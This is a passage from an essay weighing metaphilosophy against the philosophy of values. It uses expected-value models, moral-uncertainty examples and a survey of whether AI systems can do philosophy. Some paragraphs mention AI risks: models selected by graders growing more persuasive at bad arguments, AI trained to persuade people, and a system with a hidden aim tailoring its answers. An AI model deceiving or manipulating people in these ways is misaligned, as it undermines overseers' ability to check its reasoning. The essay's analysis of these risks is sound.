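This plausibly describes how some sciences began, but it is less convincing for ethics. Ruthenis suggests that a person can work out what she values by varying cases. To find out whether she objects to stealing because it is unfair or because she fears punishment, she can imagine a theft that nobody would discover. She can then look for a more general value behind several particular ones. For example, she may dislike killing, stealing and making people cry because she doesn't want to hurt anyone.

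He admits that people sometimes decide to leave out certain judgements, for instance when they ignore their violent impulses in working out what kind of person to be. He treats this as a choice of data, and thinks the reasoning is purely descriptive after that. But the woman and the man in the population example disagree about this choice. If they leave out judgements about enormous populations, they lose most of the case for quality, and if they keep them, the conflict remains. The independence test doesn't determine which they should do. Ruthenis says that how to choose the initial details is an open question even outside ethics.

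Ruthenis also treats continuing disagreement about the right concepts as a sign that nobody has found them. That is reasonable in psychology, where people would presumably accept a much better theory because its predictions were better. A moral theory makes no obvious predictions, so it might be correct and still be accepted by nobody. Ruthenis offers his definition as a starting point and doesn't use it to solve an open philosophical problem, but his essay is useful because he writes clearly enough for readers to see what is missing.

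### How anyone would recognise a solution

Ruthenis hopes that a good theory of philosophical reasoning would let people measure success in philosophy, teach it in a standard form and divide large projects among many workers. These results would be welcome, but people can also standardise a bad theory, as European universities did when they taught doctors for centuries that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids.

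A better test of a proposed method would use problems on which philosophers later found a result that nearly everyone accepts. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases, similar to the stopped clock, that convinced most philosophers that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Testers could give people the method and the philosophical literature up to 1962, and see whether they found such a case sooner than people without the method. The participants would have to be unaware of Gettier's cases, which rules out almost everyone with a philosophy degree, so less famous discoveries would make better tests. Arrhenius's theorem is a good candidate, because anyone can check a proposed proof.

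Testers could also plant subtle errors in good arguments and count how many errors people find with and without the method. This would test whether the method helps people check reasoning, even if it doesn't help them think of new ideas. Some of the arguments should support conclusions that the participants like, since people look less hard for mistakes in those.

These tests all depend on answers that philosophers already trust, so they suit a particularist better than a methodist. They are least informative about the problems for which Dai most wants a method, because those problems have no trusted answers to compare against. A method that passed the tests on fifty old problems could still fail on population ethics, but philosophers would have much better reason to try it there than if they only found the theory behind it convincing.

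## What success in each would be worth

In his LessWrong thread with Benson-Tilsen, *Philosophy as meta problem solving*, Dai wrote that solving metaphilosophy would be "of greater utility" than understanding values. He gave no figures, but we can work out what he would have to believe.

Let a complete solution to the philosophy of values be worth 1, and let solutions to all other philosophical problems be worth r in total. Solving metaphilosophy delivers neither directly, but lets people obtain a share t of both, worth t × (1 + r). Let p_m and p_v be the chances that a given amount of work, say 100 researcher-years, solves metaphilosophy or values. Metaphilosophy is then the better target when

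p_m × t × (1 + r) > p_v.

If, for illustration, t is 0.3 and r is 0.5, a solution to metaphilosophy is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 times as much as a solution to values, even though it helps with every problem. For metaphilosophy to be at least as good a target, p_m must be at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times p_v. Dai's claim that success in metaphilosophy would be worth more than success in values requires t × (1 + r) to exceed 1. With r at 0.5, a better method would have to provide more than two thirds of the value of solving all the other problems.

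The table shows how many times greater than p_v the chance p_m must be. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Share unlocked (t) | Other problems worth nothing (r = 0) | Worth half as much as values (r = 0.5) | Worth twice as much as values (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The most important input is t. Doubling t halves the required ratio, while doubling r from 0.5 to 1 only lowers the ratio from 2.2 to 1.7. People can also reasonably disagree about t by a factor of ten or more. Someone who expects metaphilosophy to help philosophers as much as logic helped mathematicians might choose 0.3, and someone who expects it to help as little as Solomonoff induction has helped working scientists might choose 0.03.

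The ratio of p_m to p_v matters just as much and is nearly as uncertain, since the estimates from past effort ranged from 1.8 to about 27. Metaphilosophy is the better target over most of that range if t is 0.3, but only near the top if t is 0.03.

If metaphilosophy takes decades, as Dai expects, t may also be much lower for the decisions he cares about than it would be with unlimited time.

### What better moral evidence is worth

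The inequality counts only complete solutions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, offer a way to value smaller advances. They use "moral information" for anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim, including arguments and experiences. They value it as a trader would value a weather forecast:

value of information = expected worth of the best decision with it − expected worth of the best decision without it.

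This is positive only if the information might change what the person does.

In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away.

1. If she buys malaria nets, every $100 provides one extra year of healthy human life, so she can expect 100,000 healthy years.
2. If she funds a campaign against battery cages, every $100 lets 3,800 hens live out their year or so without a cage, or 380 million hens in all. She is 99 per cent sure that this is worth nothing, and gives a 1 per cent chance to its being worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The campaign would then be worth 3.8 million years, so its expected worth is 38,000, and she should buy the nets.
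3. Now suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. There is a 99 per cent chance that she would still buy nets. There is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. On average, the information is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets.

If she has to pay for the information out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend $2.7 million to learn how to use the rest.

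No one can give her certainty, but she could read the literature on animal ethics to see which side has the better arguments. The table shows how much this is worth, depending on how reliably the literature favours the correct answer.

| Reliability of the literature | Her confidence that hens matter if it says they do | Value of consulting it, in healthy years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 37,000 |
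| 90% | 8.3% | about 23,000 |
| 75% | 2.9% | about 3,000 |
| 70% | 2.3% | 0 |

Her confidence stays low because she was so sceptical at the start that most verdicts in favour of the hens would be false alarms. If verdicts were 70 per cent reliable, the campaign's expected value after a favourable one would be only about 87,000 years, so she would buy the nets whichever verdict she read.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't discuss metaphilosophy, but Dai could use their example to argue for it. If better methods raised the reliability of moral philosophy from 75 to 90 per cent, consulting it would be worth almost eight times as much to the decision-maker in the example, and others facing similar decisions could benefit too. Discovering that philosophers are less reliable than people think would also be useful. If she trusted the literature at 90 per cent when its true reliability was 70 per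 cent, a verdict in favour of the hens would lead her to switch, and switching would lose about 12,500 healthy years on average.

Moral philosophers can also make conclusions about animals more reliable by finding mistakes in particular arguments. A method is no use to someone with a moral question until somebody has applied it to that question.

The figures are partly invented. The facts about nets and hens were accurate when the book appeared, and the book says the moral opinions could roughly have been those of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, at one time. A reliability of 90 per cent is harder to believe. The book uses the majority opinion of philosophers as a proxy for the weight of argument, but philosophers are split three ways on the correct theory of right action, so no theory has a majority.

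The paper also notes that foundations and governments almost never pay for moral evidence. By this measure, research that nobody will act on has no value, however good it is. This problem affects both subjects, but perhaps metaphilosophy more, because a foundation can immediately see how to act on a finding in the philosophy of values, such as one about hens.

### How much a moral mistake could cost

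The hen example concerns a single grant, but *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that modest moral errors could lose most of the value of the whole future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live almost as they like, with little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Most people would consider this close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether it is even "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best future humanity could realistically achieve. On their measure, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term human extinction is better than the second for certain.

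They list many mistakes that the inhabitants of such a world might never notice. If a larger population of happy people is better, a civilisation that stays around one star misses nearly all the value it could create. People might treat conscious software as property, or they might give it the vote, be outnumbered, and lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human life. They might fill the universe with simple machines in a state of bliss when friendship and knowledge matter too, or devote enormous resources to friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

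A simple model shows how a few such mistakes compound. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more, and about 1.5 per cent are worth 0.24 or more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also look for a moral view on which a very good future would be easy to reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, people could get close to it with far fewer resources. But if good and bad things each count towards a separate limit, a civilisation spread across all those galaxies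 would fall short even if it used only one part in 10²² of its resources badly.

The remaining view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. A tiny change in a huge civilisation's balance of good and bad could then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one, which they find implausible.

Their conclusion depends heavily on measuring value by gambles. Someone who could have the common-sense utopia for certain would need to be very confident in a moral theory to risk extinction for something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but think theories that respect it have worse problems. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one needn't be barren or hollow, though a reader could equally conclude from this that the scale is flawed.

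Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a mostly great future may still be possible. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, considers whether people might aim at the good in the same way. It reports that MacAskill once thought the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and now thinks 5 to 10 per cent. The commenter who hoped to secure 80 to 90 per cent through philosophy and moral trade was far more optimistic.

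### Fixing one mistake or many

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a more damaging objection in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. The more fragile the future is, the less there is to gain by correcting any particular mistake. If the future's value depends on getting very many things right, people who fix one mistake will still make most of the others. They might multiply the future's value by ten and still leave it a tiny fraction of the best. Much more is at stake in a world where people would get nearly everything right unless some catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, prevented it.

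MacAskill answered that this is right if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five. He added that people could try to improve all the factors together. Moorhouse pointed out that the average future improves if the factors become more correlated. In the model, if all five always had the same value, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though no factor would be better on average.

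This exchange is more relevant than the essay to the choice between metaphilosophy and values. Fragility by itself makes success in either subject more valuable, and if it multiplies both values by the same amount, the inequality doesn't change. The choice depends on how many factors each success would improve.

A small improvement in every area can be worth more than a perfect solution in one. Suppose all five factors are 0.5, so the value of the future, which is their product, is 0.031. Completely solving population ethics might raise one factor to 1, which would double that value. Better philosophical methods would do as well by raising each factor to about 0.57. If they raised each to 0.6, the value would be 0.078, or two and a half times the original.

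But population ethics is only part of the philosophy of values. Most of the errors that Moorhouse and MacAskill list are about questions of value, such as how to weigh suffering against happiness, whether diversity matters and what makes a life go well. If a full solution to the philosophy of values raised four of the five factors to 1, the future would be worth 0.5. To match that, metaphilosophy would have to raise every factor to 0.87. On this model, metaphilosophy is therefore a better target than a single moral question, but not a better target than the whole of ethics if a complete solution can be found.

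### How the answer depends on metaethics

The calculations so far assume that "solving values" means finding a correct answer, which moral realists believe exists. If moral realists are right, philosophers in different traditions are looking for the same thing, and a reliable method should lead them towards it. A solution would also be worth something to everyone, though people might learn what is right and not care. *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes a woman who wants to help the poor, and would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better, from one who wants to do whatever is best. Learning the solution would change only what the second woman does.

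If anti-realists are right, people who share a method may not reach the same moral conclusions. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that ethics has many "free parameters". Two people who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide which kind of experience is best, and without moral facts there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to give the same answer. Present agreement is weak evidence against this, because people who started with similar views would still be close after a little reflection, even if much more reflection could lead them far apart.

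To include this in the inequality, we can give values and the other problems separate shares, t_v and t_o, so that solving metaphilosophy is worth t_v + t_o × r. Suppose, again only for illustration, that both shares are 0.3 under realism, but that t_v falls to 0.1 under anti-realism because no method can settle people's starting points. If r is 0.5, solving metaphilosophy is then worth 0.25 instead of 0.45, and p_m must be 4 times p_v instead of 2.2 times.

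A funder who estimated the true ratio at 3 would then choose metaphilosophy under realism and values under anti-realism. If she thought realism and anti-realism equally likely, metaphilosophy would be slightly ahead, averaging 1.05 against 1 for values. Learning which view was true would raise her expected result to 1.175, so by the reasoning of the hen example she should be willing to spend about a tenth of her budget to find out. But metaethicists have worked on that question for a long time without settling it, so she probably couldn't buy an answer for that amount.

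Under anti-realism, what is good for people to pursue depends on their own attitudes, so a philosopher can at most help them work out what they would want after careful thought. Success with one group may not help another, which would lower the value of success in ethics too and bring the required ratio back down. Benson-Tilsen's question of what drives a mind would also become more important, because people would need to know what their attitudes are and how those attitudes change.

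*Moral Uncertainty* raises a further difficulty for non-cognitivists, the anti-realists who hold that moral judgements express something like desire or approval rather than belief. They have to explain what it is to be unsure whether an act is right. Andrew Sepielli suggested that being more certain an act is right means being more strongly in favour of something such as praising people for it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that a woman who becomes listless may care less about praising charity work without becoming any less sure that it is right. If non-cognitivists can't explain moral uncertainty, they can't easily explain the value of moral information either. They could still say that the foundation head is uncertain what she would care about after more reflection, and the arithmetic about hens would be the same.

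MacAskill thinks people should act mostly as if a wide range of thinkers would converge under good conditions. One reason is that a person can usually do more good in such a world, because so much else is likely to go well. That would favour the calculation under realism. His other reason, which he calls much more debatable, is that he expects to care more about what happens if there is convergence. A committed anti-realist could reply that her daughter's happiness matters to her just as much even if nobody else would ever come to agree.

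### When other problems matter through values

The inequality adds r to the worth of values, which assumes that solutions to other problems are useful even without a solution to values. This assumption is doubtful for consciousness. Someone who discovered which computer programs have experiences, but did not know whether experiences matter, would hardly know what to do with the discovery. If all other problems were like this, r would be zero for a person who had not solved values, and with t at 0.3, metaphilosophy's chance of success would need to be 3.3 times that of values instead of 2.2 times.

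But the worth of solving values also depends on answers to other problems. We could have a correct theory that suffering is bad and still not know whether a particular program suffers. Suppose a solution to values is worth only 0.5 without answers to the other problems, those answers are worth nothing without it, and together they are worth 1. If a solved metaphilosophy has a 30 per cent chance of leading to solutions to both at once, it is worth 0.3, and p_m needs to be only 1.7 times p_v. If it has an independent 30 per cent chance of leading to each, it is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195, and the required ratio is 2.6. So metaphilosophy doesn't lose its advantage just because other problems matter through values. It does best when people need several answers together and the same method can supply them all.

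Decision theory fits this picture less well than consciousness does. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of mistakes includes failing to take part in acausal trade, in which distant civilisations that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. They present this only as a possibility, since the theory behind such trade may be wrong. If the theory is right, people with ordinary aims could gain from such trade without having solved ethics. Dai recalls in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he took up decision theory partly because he thought it might be important to get it right for AI. An AI that makes decisions badly could fail at almost any goal, so a better decision theory has some value even to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good. But if their goals are bad enough, helping them make better decisions does harm.

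## Whether AI systems could do the work

Solving a problem today does less good if AI systems would have solved it a few years later anyway. The choice between metaphilosophy and the philosophy of values therefore depends partly on which one people can safely leave to AI.

### Philosophy with a deadline

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He described a discovery as moving information from a later time to an earlier one. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2026 that others would have proved in 2030, the world can use it four years earlier. Bostrom expected superintelligent machines, or people with enhanced intelligence, to answer fundamental questions much better than anyone can now. He suggested that philosophers postpone some of the eternal questions and meanwhile try to make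 sure that humanity will have such successors. He thought some of the best minds might want to move to problems where a slightly earlier answer makes a difference, though he said in a footnote that he wasn't asking everyone to stop.

The mathematician Olle Häggström largely agreed, but in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) he pointed out an odd result of Bostrom's measure. Two groups had announced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. If the conjecture would otherwise have stayed open for another ten years, the two groups together saved ten years, yet by Bostrom's measure each group's work is worthless because the other delivered the result just as early. Philosophers and AI developers could also make the opposite mistake, by each leaving the same question to the other. In January 2024 Dai complained that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on how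 it reasons about philosophy.

A commenter on Häggström's post objected that it is usually hard to know when people will need a result. For example, Google's search engine originally relied on a matrix theorem that was almost a century old. Finding the theorem fifty years later wouldn't have mattered, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered a great deal.

*Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes time-sensitive problems from timeless ones. Checking AI philosophy is time-sensitive by that standard, because people need some way to judge an AI's philosophy before they rely on it. Most of population ethics looks fairly timeless, since nobody has to decide soon how many people should live in a galaxy.

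We can make this more exact. Let *a* be the chance that AI systems find the right answer to some question before people need it, and *b* the chance that people can then tell that it is right. AI makes a human answer unnecessary only if both happen. If V is what an answer would be worth, finding it now is worth

V × (1 − a × b).

The table starts from an invented value of 0.3 for *b*.

| Chance that AI finds the answer in time (a) | Worth of a human answer now | Gain from raising b from 0.3 to 0.6 |
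|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 V | 0.03 V |
| 50% | 0.85 V | 0.15 V |
| 90% | 0.73 V | 0.27 V |

As AI gets better at philosophy, it becomes less valuable for people to answer questions themselves and more valuable for them to be able to recognise a good answer. The gain in the last column also applies to every question that people leave to AI, whereas a human answer settles only one.

This favours the half of Dai's project that is about checking philosophical reasoning, but not the half about reproducing it, because AI might do that too. If people can already recognise good philosophy, *b* is close to 1 and metaphilosophers have little to add.

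### Why AI might learn science first

Dai made his complaint in the essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, where he also explained why he expects *a* to be low. Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures, made beautiful landscapes for him but often gave people four or six fingers. The explanations he had seen included the small part hands take up in most pictures and the poor quality of many of the examples the program learned from. Dai thought the same was true of philosophy, because there isn't much good philosophy to learn from and a lot of writing that is called philosophy is no help.

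He expected developers to fix the hands eventually, because anyone can spot a sixth finger, photographers can easily supply more pictures, and people understand how hands work. But in philosophy, nobody can easily tell whether a model is improving, quickly produce more good work, or say exactly what makes it good.

Dai noted in a later comment that image generators had become much better at drawing hands. This fits his argument, since developers had the kind of feedback on hands that he thinks they lack in philosophy. He added that leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. When the picture showed eight fingers, three of the models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. Drawing a good hand and judging one seem to be partly separate abilities, and the same may be true of producing and judging arguments.

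Another commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, but that people pay more attention to fingers. If so, philosophy may be more like the landscapes, because an AI could make serious mistakes about consciousness or infinity that few readers would notice.

Another participant thought people would easily notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy, and wouldn't willingly give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. He also argued that bad work that looks good is a problem in other fields as well as philosophy. An AI could propose an economic policy that impresses everyone and fails, so he thought researchers should look for ways to reward honest and competent work of every kind.

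Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He worried more that people might permanently lock in their present values, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or ideology, or that AI systems trained to persuade would win them over with bad arguments. That explains why mistakes in philosophy could be worse, but not why philosophy needs its own solution. A general way to reward honest work would also help philosophy, but researchers would again have to test it on questions whose answers they already trust.

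Dai has also described a case in which an AI that sincerely serves its user has to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and whether to modify itself. The user may be no better at philosophy than the AI, and the AI may be unable to predict what she would conclude after years of thought. It then has to rely on its own philosophical judgement, however poor that is.

In June 2026, Forethought's interviewer and Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. By "wisdom" they meant competence in both philosophy and strategy. A lag in strategy would also be dangerous, because the results of a long-term plan may arrive too late for anyone to correct it.

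### If philosophy is one more science

Williamson's view that philosophy is a science like any other suggests a more hopeful forecast. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes that if developers can build AI systems that automate the natural and formal sciences, they can also build ones that automate philosophy. Philosophers and scientists use many of the same methods, so a system that has learned the methods of science should be able to use those of philosophy. And if philosophers make progress in small steps, without depending on rare geniuses, thousands of copies of an AI could each work on a small part of a problem.

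Dai wrote in 2023 that he would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both, given how little people understand philosophical reasoning. His suspicion is reasonable, because developers can reward a model for a proof that a computer accepts or a prediction that comes true. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 will soon make a system fail at something, but holding a terrible moral theory might never do so.

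One can also accept Williamson's view and still share Dai's worry, because the other sciences vary widely in how easily their answers can be checked. Historians, for example, can't rerun the French Revolution to test their explanations of it. If philosophy is about as hard to automate as the more speculative parts of history, AI systems could master physics and chemistry long before they were any good at philosophy.

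### Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he gives odds of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks that even AI systems that didn't find the right answers would probably come closer to them than humans do.

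His 60 per cent estimate concerns what is possible in principle, and he gives no date. It is not an estimate of *a*, which also requires the answer to arrive in time. Someone who accepted his figure and gave the answer an even chance of arriving in time would put *a* at 30 per cent.

Adelstein's main argument starts from the philosophical knowledge people already have. For example, they know that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a longer past, although no experiment could show this. Evolution favoured people who had children, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product. If evolution produced some philosophical knowledge without selecting for it, he argues, developers who aim at philosophical ability should produce much more.

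This is a good reason to think that AI can do philosophy at all, but a weaker reason to expect it to do philosophy well, because developers can train only for what they know how to reward. If they reward answers that please readers, they are selecting for something other than good philosophy, as evolution did.

He also considers whether an AI would have to be conscious to understand some questions, such as why pain is bad. He suggests that an unconscious AI might pick up the relevant intuitions from human writing, and that if that isn't enough, developers could build a conscious one. But they would first have to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they would want the AI to answer.

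### Models that grade their successors

Adelstein's first proposal for getting good philosophy out of AI works like a ladder:

1. Human philosophers grade AI models on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers train the models to earn better grades.
2. When the models have become somewhat better than the philosophers, they grade the next generation.
3. Each generation then grades the one after it.

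The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. People can often do this. Many students can tell that Parfit is an exceptionally good philosopher, though very few of them could have written *Reasons and Persons*.

Adelstein admits that the ladder might not lead to the truth. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, and grading their reasoning would then never settle which of them is right. At some level, the graders might also lose the ability to recognise work better than their own. In Adelstein's interview with Forethought, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires.

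A related problem is that graders may confuse skill with persuasiveness. Suppose that a model's grade is the sum of the two, and that models vary independently and equally in both. A model that scores ten points above the average will then, on average, be five points more skilful and five points more persuasive. If developers repeat this selection for ten generations, each time starting from the model they chose, the last model will on average be 50 points better at philosophy. It will also be 50 points better at making bad arguments convincing, which will make its work much harder for people to check.

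Graders may also penalise conclusions that merely seem strange. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, but he never published it. A panel of his contemporaries would probably have given the same argument a low grade. Adelstein wants graders to judge the reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion, but he allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning. Graders would still have to decide when an answer is wrong enough to count as such evidence.

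### Methods tested on questions with known answers

Adelstein thinks a proposal by Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad rules for reasoning. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, another on general principles, and others might put more weight on simplicity or on fitting all the evidence. The developers would see which systems did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask those systems the questions whose answers nobody can check.

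This might help the woman and the man who disagreed about the repugnant conclusion. A system that discounts intuitions about very large numbers would probably estimate quantities better. If the developers chose it for that reason, it would presumably also discount the woman's rejection of that conclusion and lean towards the man's view. The developers would then have made progress on population ethics without knowing the right answers in advance.

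But Shulman's tests can't check whether moral judgements about large numbers go wrong in the same way as estimates do. Many differences between constitutions would also not affect the results. For example, two systems could forecast the weather equally well and disagree completely about whether equality matters for its own sake.

Adelstein accepts that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for uncheckable ones, and that reaching a correct moral view may require starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack ordinary human biases, such as our failure to imagine large numbers. He also suggests using several of these plans and trusting the answers they have in common.

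Agreement among AI systems would be good evidence if the systems were independent. If they had all learned from the same human books, they could repeat the mistakes in those books, just as two thermometers from a faulty batch can show the same wrong temperature.

Both plans require some metaphilosophy. Someone has to decide what the initial graders in the ladder should reward, and someone has to argue for Shulman's plan that a method's success in forecasting is a reason to trust it in ethics. Both tasks raise questions about what makes philosophical reasoning good. Neither requires a complete theory, though, so the plans make a clearer case for a few years of metaphilosophy than for Dai's full project.

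### What researchers have measured

Researchers have published few tests of how well language models do philosophy, and most of these check whether models can recognise, imitate or apply it.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is the most relevant to the ladder, because it tests how well models judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4.1, for example, and Claude Opus 4 above Claude Opus 3. The paper gives two reasons why better models might not have been better judges: models learn from bad philosophy as well as good, and safety training could make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

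In a typical failure, a model reached the wrong verdict after little reasoning. The researchers could get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes by giving them a few worked examples.

This is some evidence against Dai, because it suggests that philosophical judgement improves with general ability. But he predicts that philosophy will lag behind science, and that gap could grow even while both improve. Ranking models against each other also doesn't show how any of them compares with a good philosopher.

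*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether models can understand legal philosophy, such as a judge's view of what law is and where it comes from, and whether they can apply it in legal reasoning. This ability is useful because an AI that serves people with different moral views should be able to reason from each of them. But a model could follow every judge's philosophy perfectly and still not help decide which judge is right.

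Other studies compare models with people. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, cites work suggesting that GPT-3 could write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. In the best-known study, from 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and asked both the same ten questions. They then asked 25 experts on Dennett to pick out his answer to each question from a set that also included four by the model. The experts were right 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have made them right 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers had expected 80 per cent. GPT-3 is now very old, and the study measured how much its answers sounded like Dennett's, not how good they were.

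In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 moral dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This shows that people approve of a model's moral advice, but Dai worries that they might approve of bad advice. The result is therefore a reason for caution about training AI philosophers on ordinary readers' ratings.

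The only test here of whether a model can produce new philosophy is very small. *can ai make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, apparently by Michael Dickens, argues that AI will be relatively bad at most philosophy because people can't judge the results. It makes an exception for proofs like Arrhenius's, which people can check. The hard part of such a proof is finding a set of conditions that leads to an interesting result, which an AI could do by trying many sets.

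He asked Claude for a new impossibility proof in three separate sessions, with different guidance each time. Claude's proofs were:

- that taking moral uncertainty into account doesn't avoid Arrhenius's theorem, which he found somewhat interesting but obvious
- a result about combining total welfare with concern for the worst-off, in which one definition did all the work
- a result about how AI systems should behave, which was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970

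A commenter pointed out that the first proof introduced an assumption it never used. Claude noticed the weaknesses of the second and third proofs without being asked. This is encouraging, since a model that can reject its own bad proofs could search through thousands of attempts. But three attempts with one judge and no human comparison are very little evidence.

The same commenter had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, even at understanding a view and its implications. He suggested that they learn from very little bad mathematics but an enormous amount of bad philosophy. By contrast, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. Adelstein ranks current models below doctoral students but above most undergraduates.

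These impressions are compatible, because an AI can be a very good assistant without being a good philosopher. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, written in the GPT-4 era, Clay and Ontiveros argued that AI tools could do as much for philosophy as writing did. They imagined programs that find relevant papers, put arguments into formal logic, answer as a follower of Plato would, and work out how thousands of philosophical claims bear on each other.

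Programs that check whether a set of claims is consistent would help both ethicists and metaphilosophers. Parfit could have used one to find out within minutes that his conditions on populations were inconsistent, though not to decide which one to give up.

A better test of Dai's prediction would compare models with philosophers on questions that philosophers settled only after the models finished training. Such questions are rare, so researchers could instead give the test based on Gettier's cases to a model trained only on texts from before 1963. If the model passed easily but did badly at comparable discoveries in ethics, the result would also show which part of philosophy is safer to leave to AI.

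### Which subject is harder to leave to AI

AI could probably do much of the philosophy of values. Systems that search for theorems, trace the implications of moral views and look for counterexamples would speed up normative ethics and axiology, and philosophers could check much of their output. The final choice between consistent moral views is harder to hand over. Adelstein thinks that if moral truths depend on people's attitudes, AI would find them more easily, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. That is true of some circumstances, but nobody can test an AI's prediction of what a person would conclude after a thousand years of careful reflection, or after the same reflection with the arguments in a different order.

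Benson-Tilsen's question about what drives a mind is harder to postpone than population ethics. People would want at least a partial answer before they relied on an AI's philosophy, because a system with a hidden aim could give them whatever answers served that aim. Researchers can make some progress on the question by experimenting on existing models, which gives them a kind of feedback that moral philosophers lack.

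Metaphilosophy is harder to leave to AI than most of the philosophy of values, because people need some metaphilosophy to judge the philosophical work they hand over. If an AI produced a theory of good philosophical reasoning which implied that the AI reasoned well, the theory might be correct, but people would need some independent way to check it, because the AI would in effect be assessing its own reasoning.

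Metaphilosophers have to do only a small part of the work before AI systems can help. They don't need a finished general theory, but they do need to know enough to grade the first generation of AI philosophers and to notice when an argument is persuasive for the wrong reasons. As Carlsmith argues about philosophy in general, they can take the next few steps without knowing the whole path. AI systems could do much of the remaining work on philosophical method, including most of what Dai would need for a complete theory, as long as people could check it along the way.
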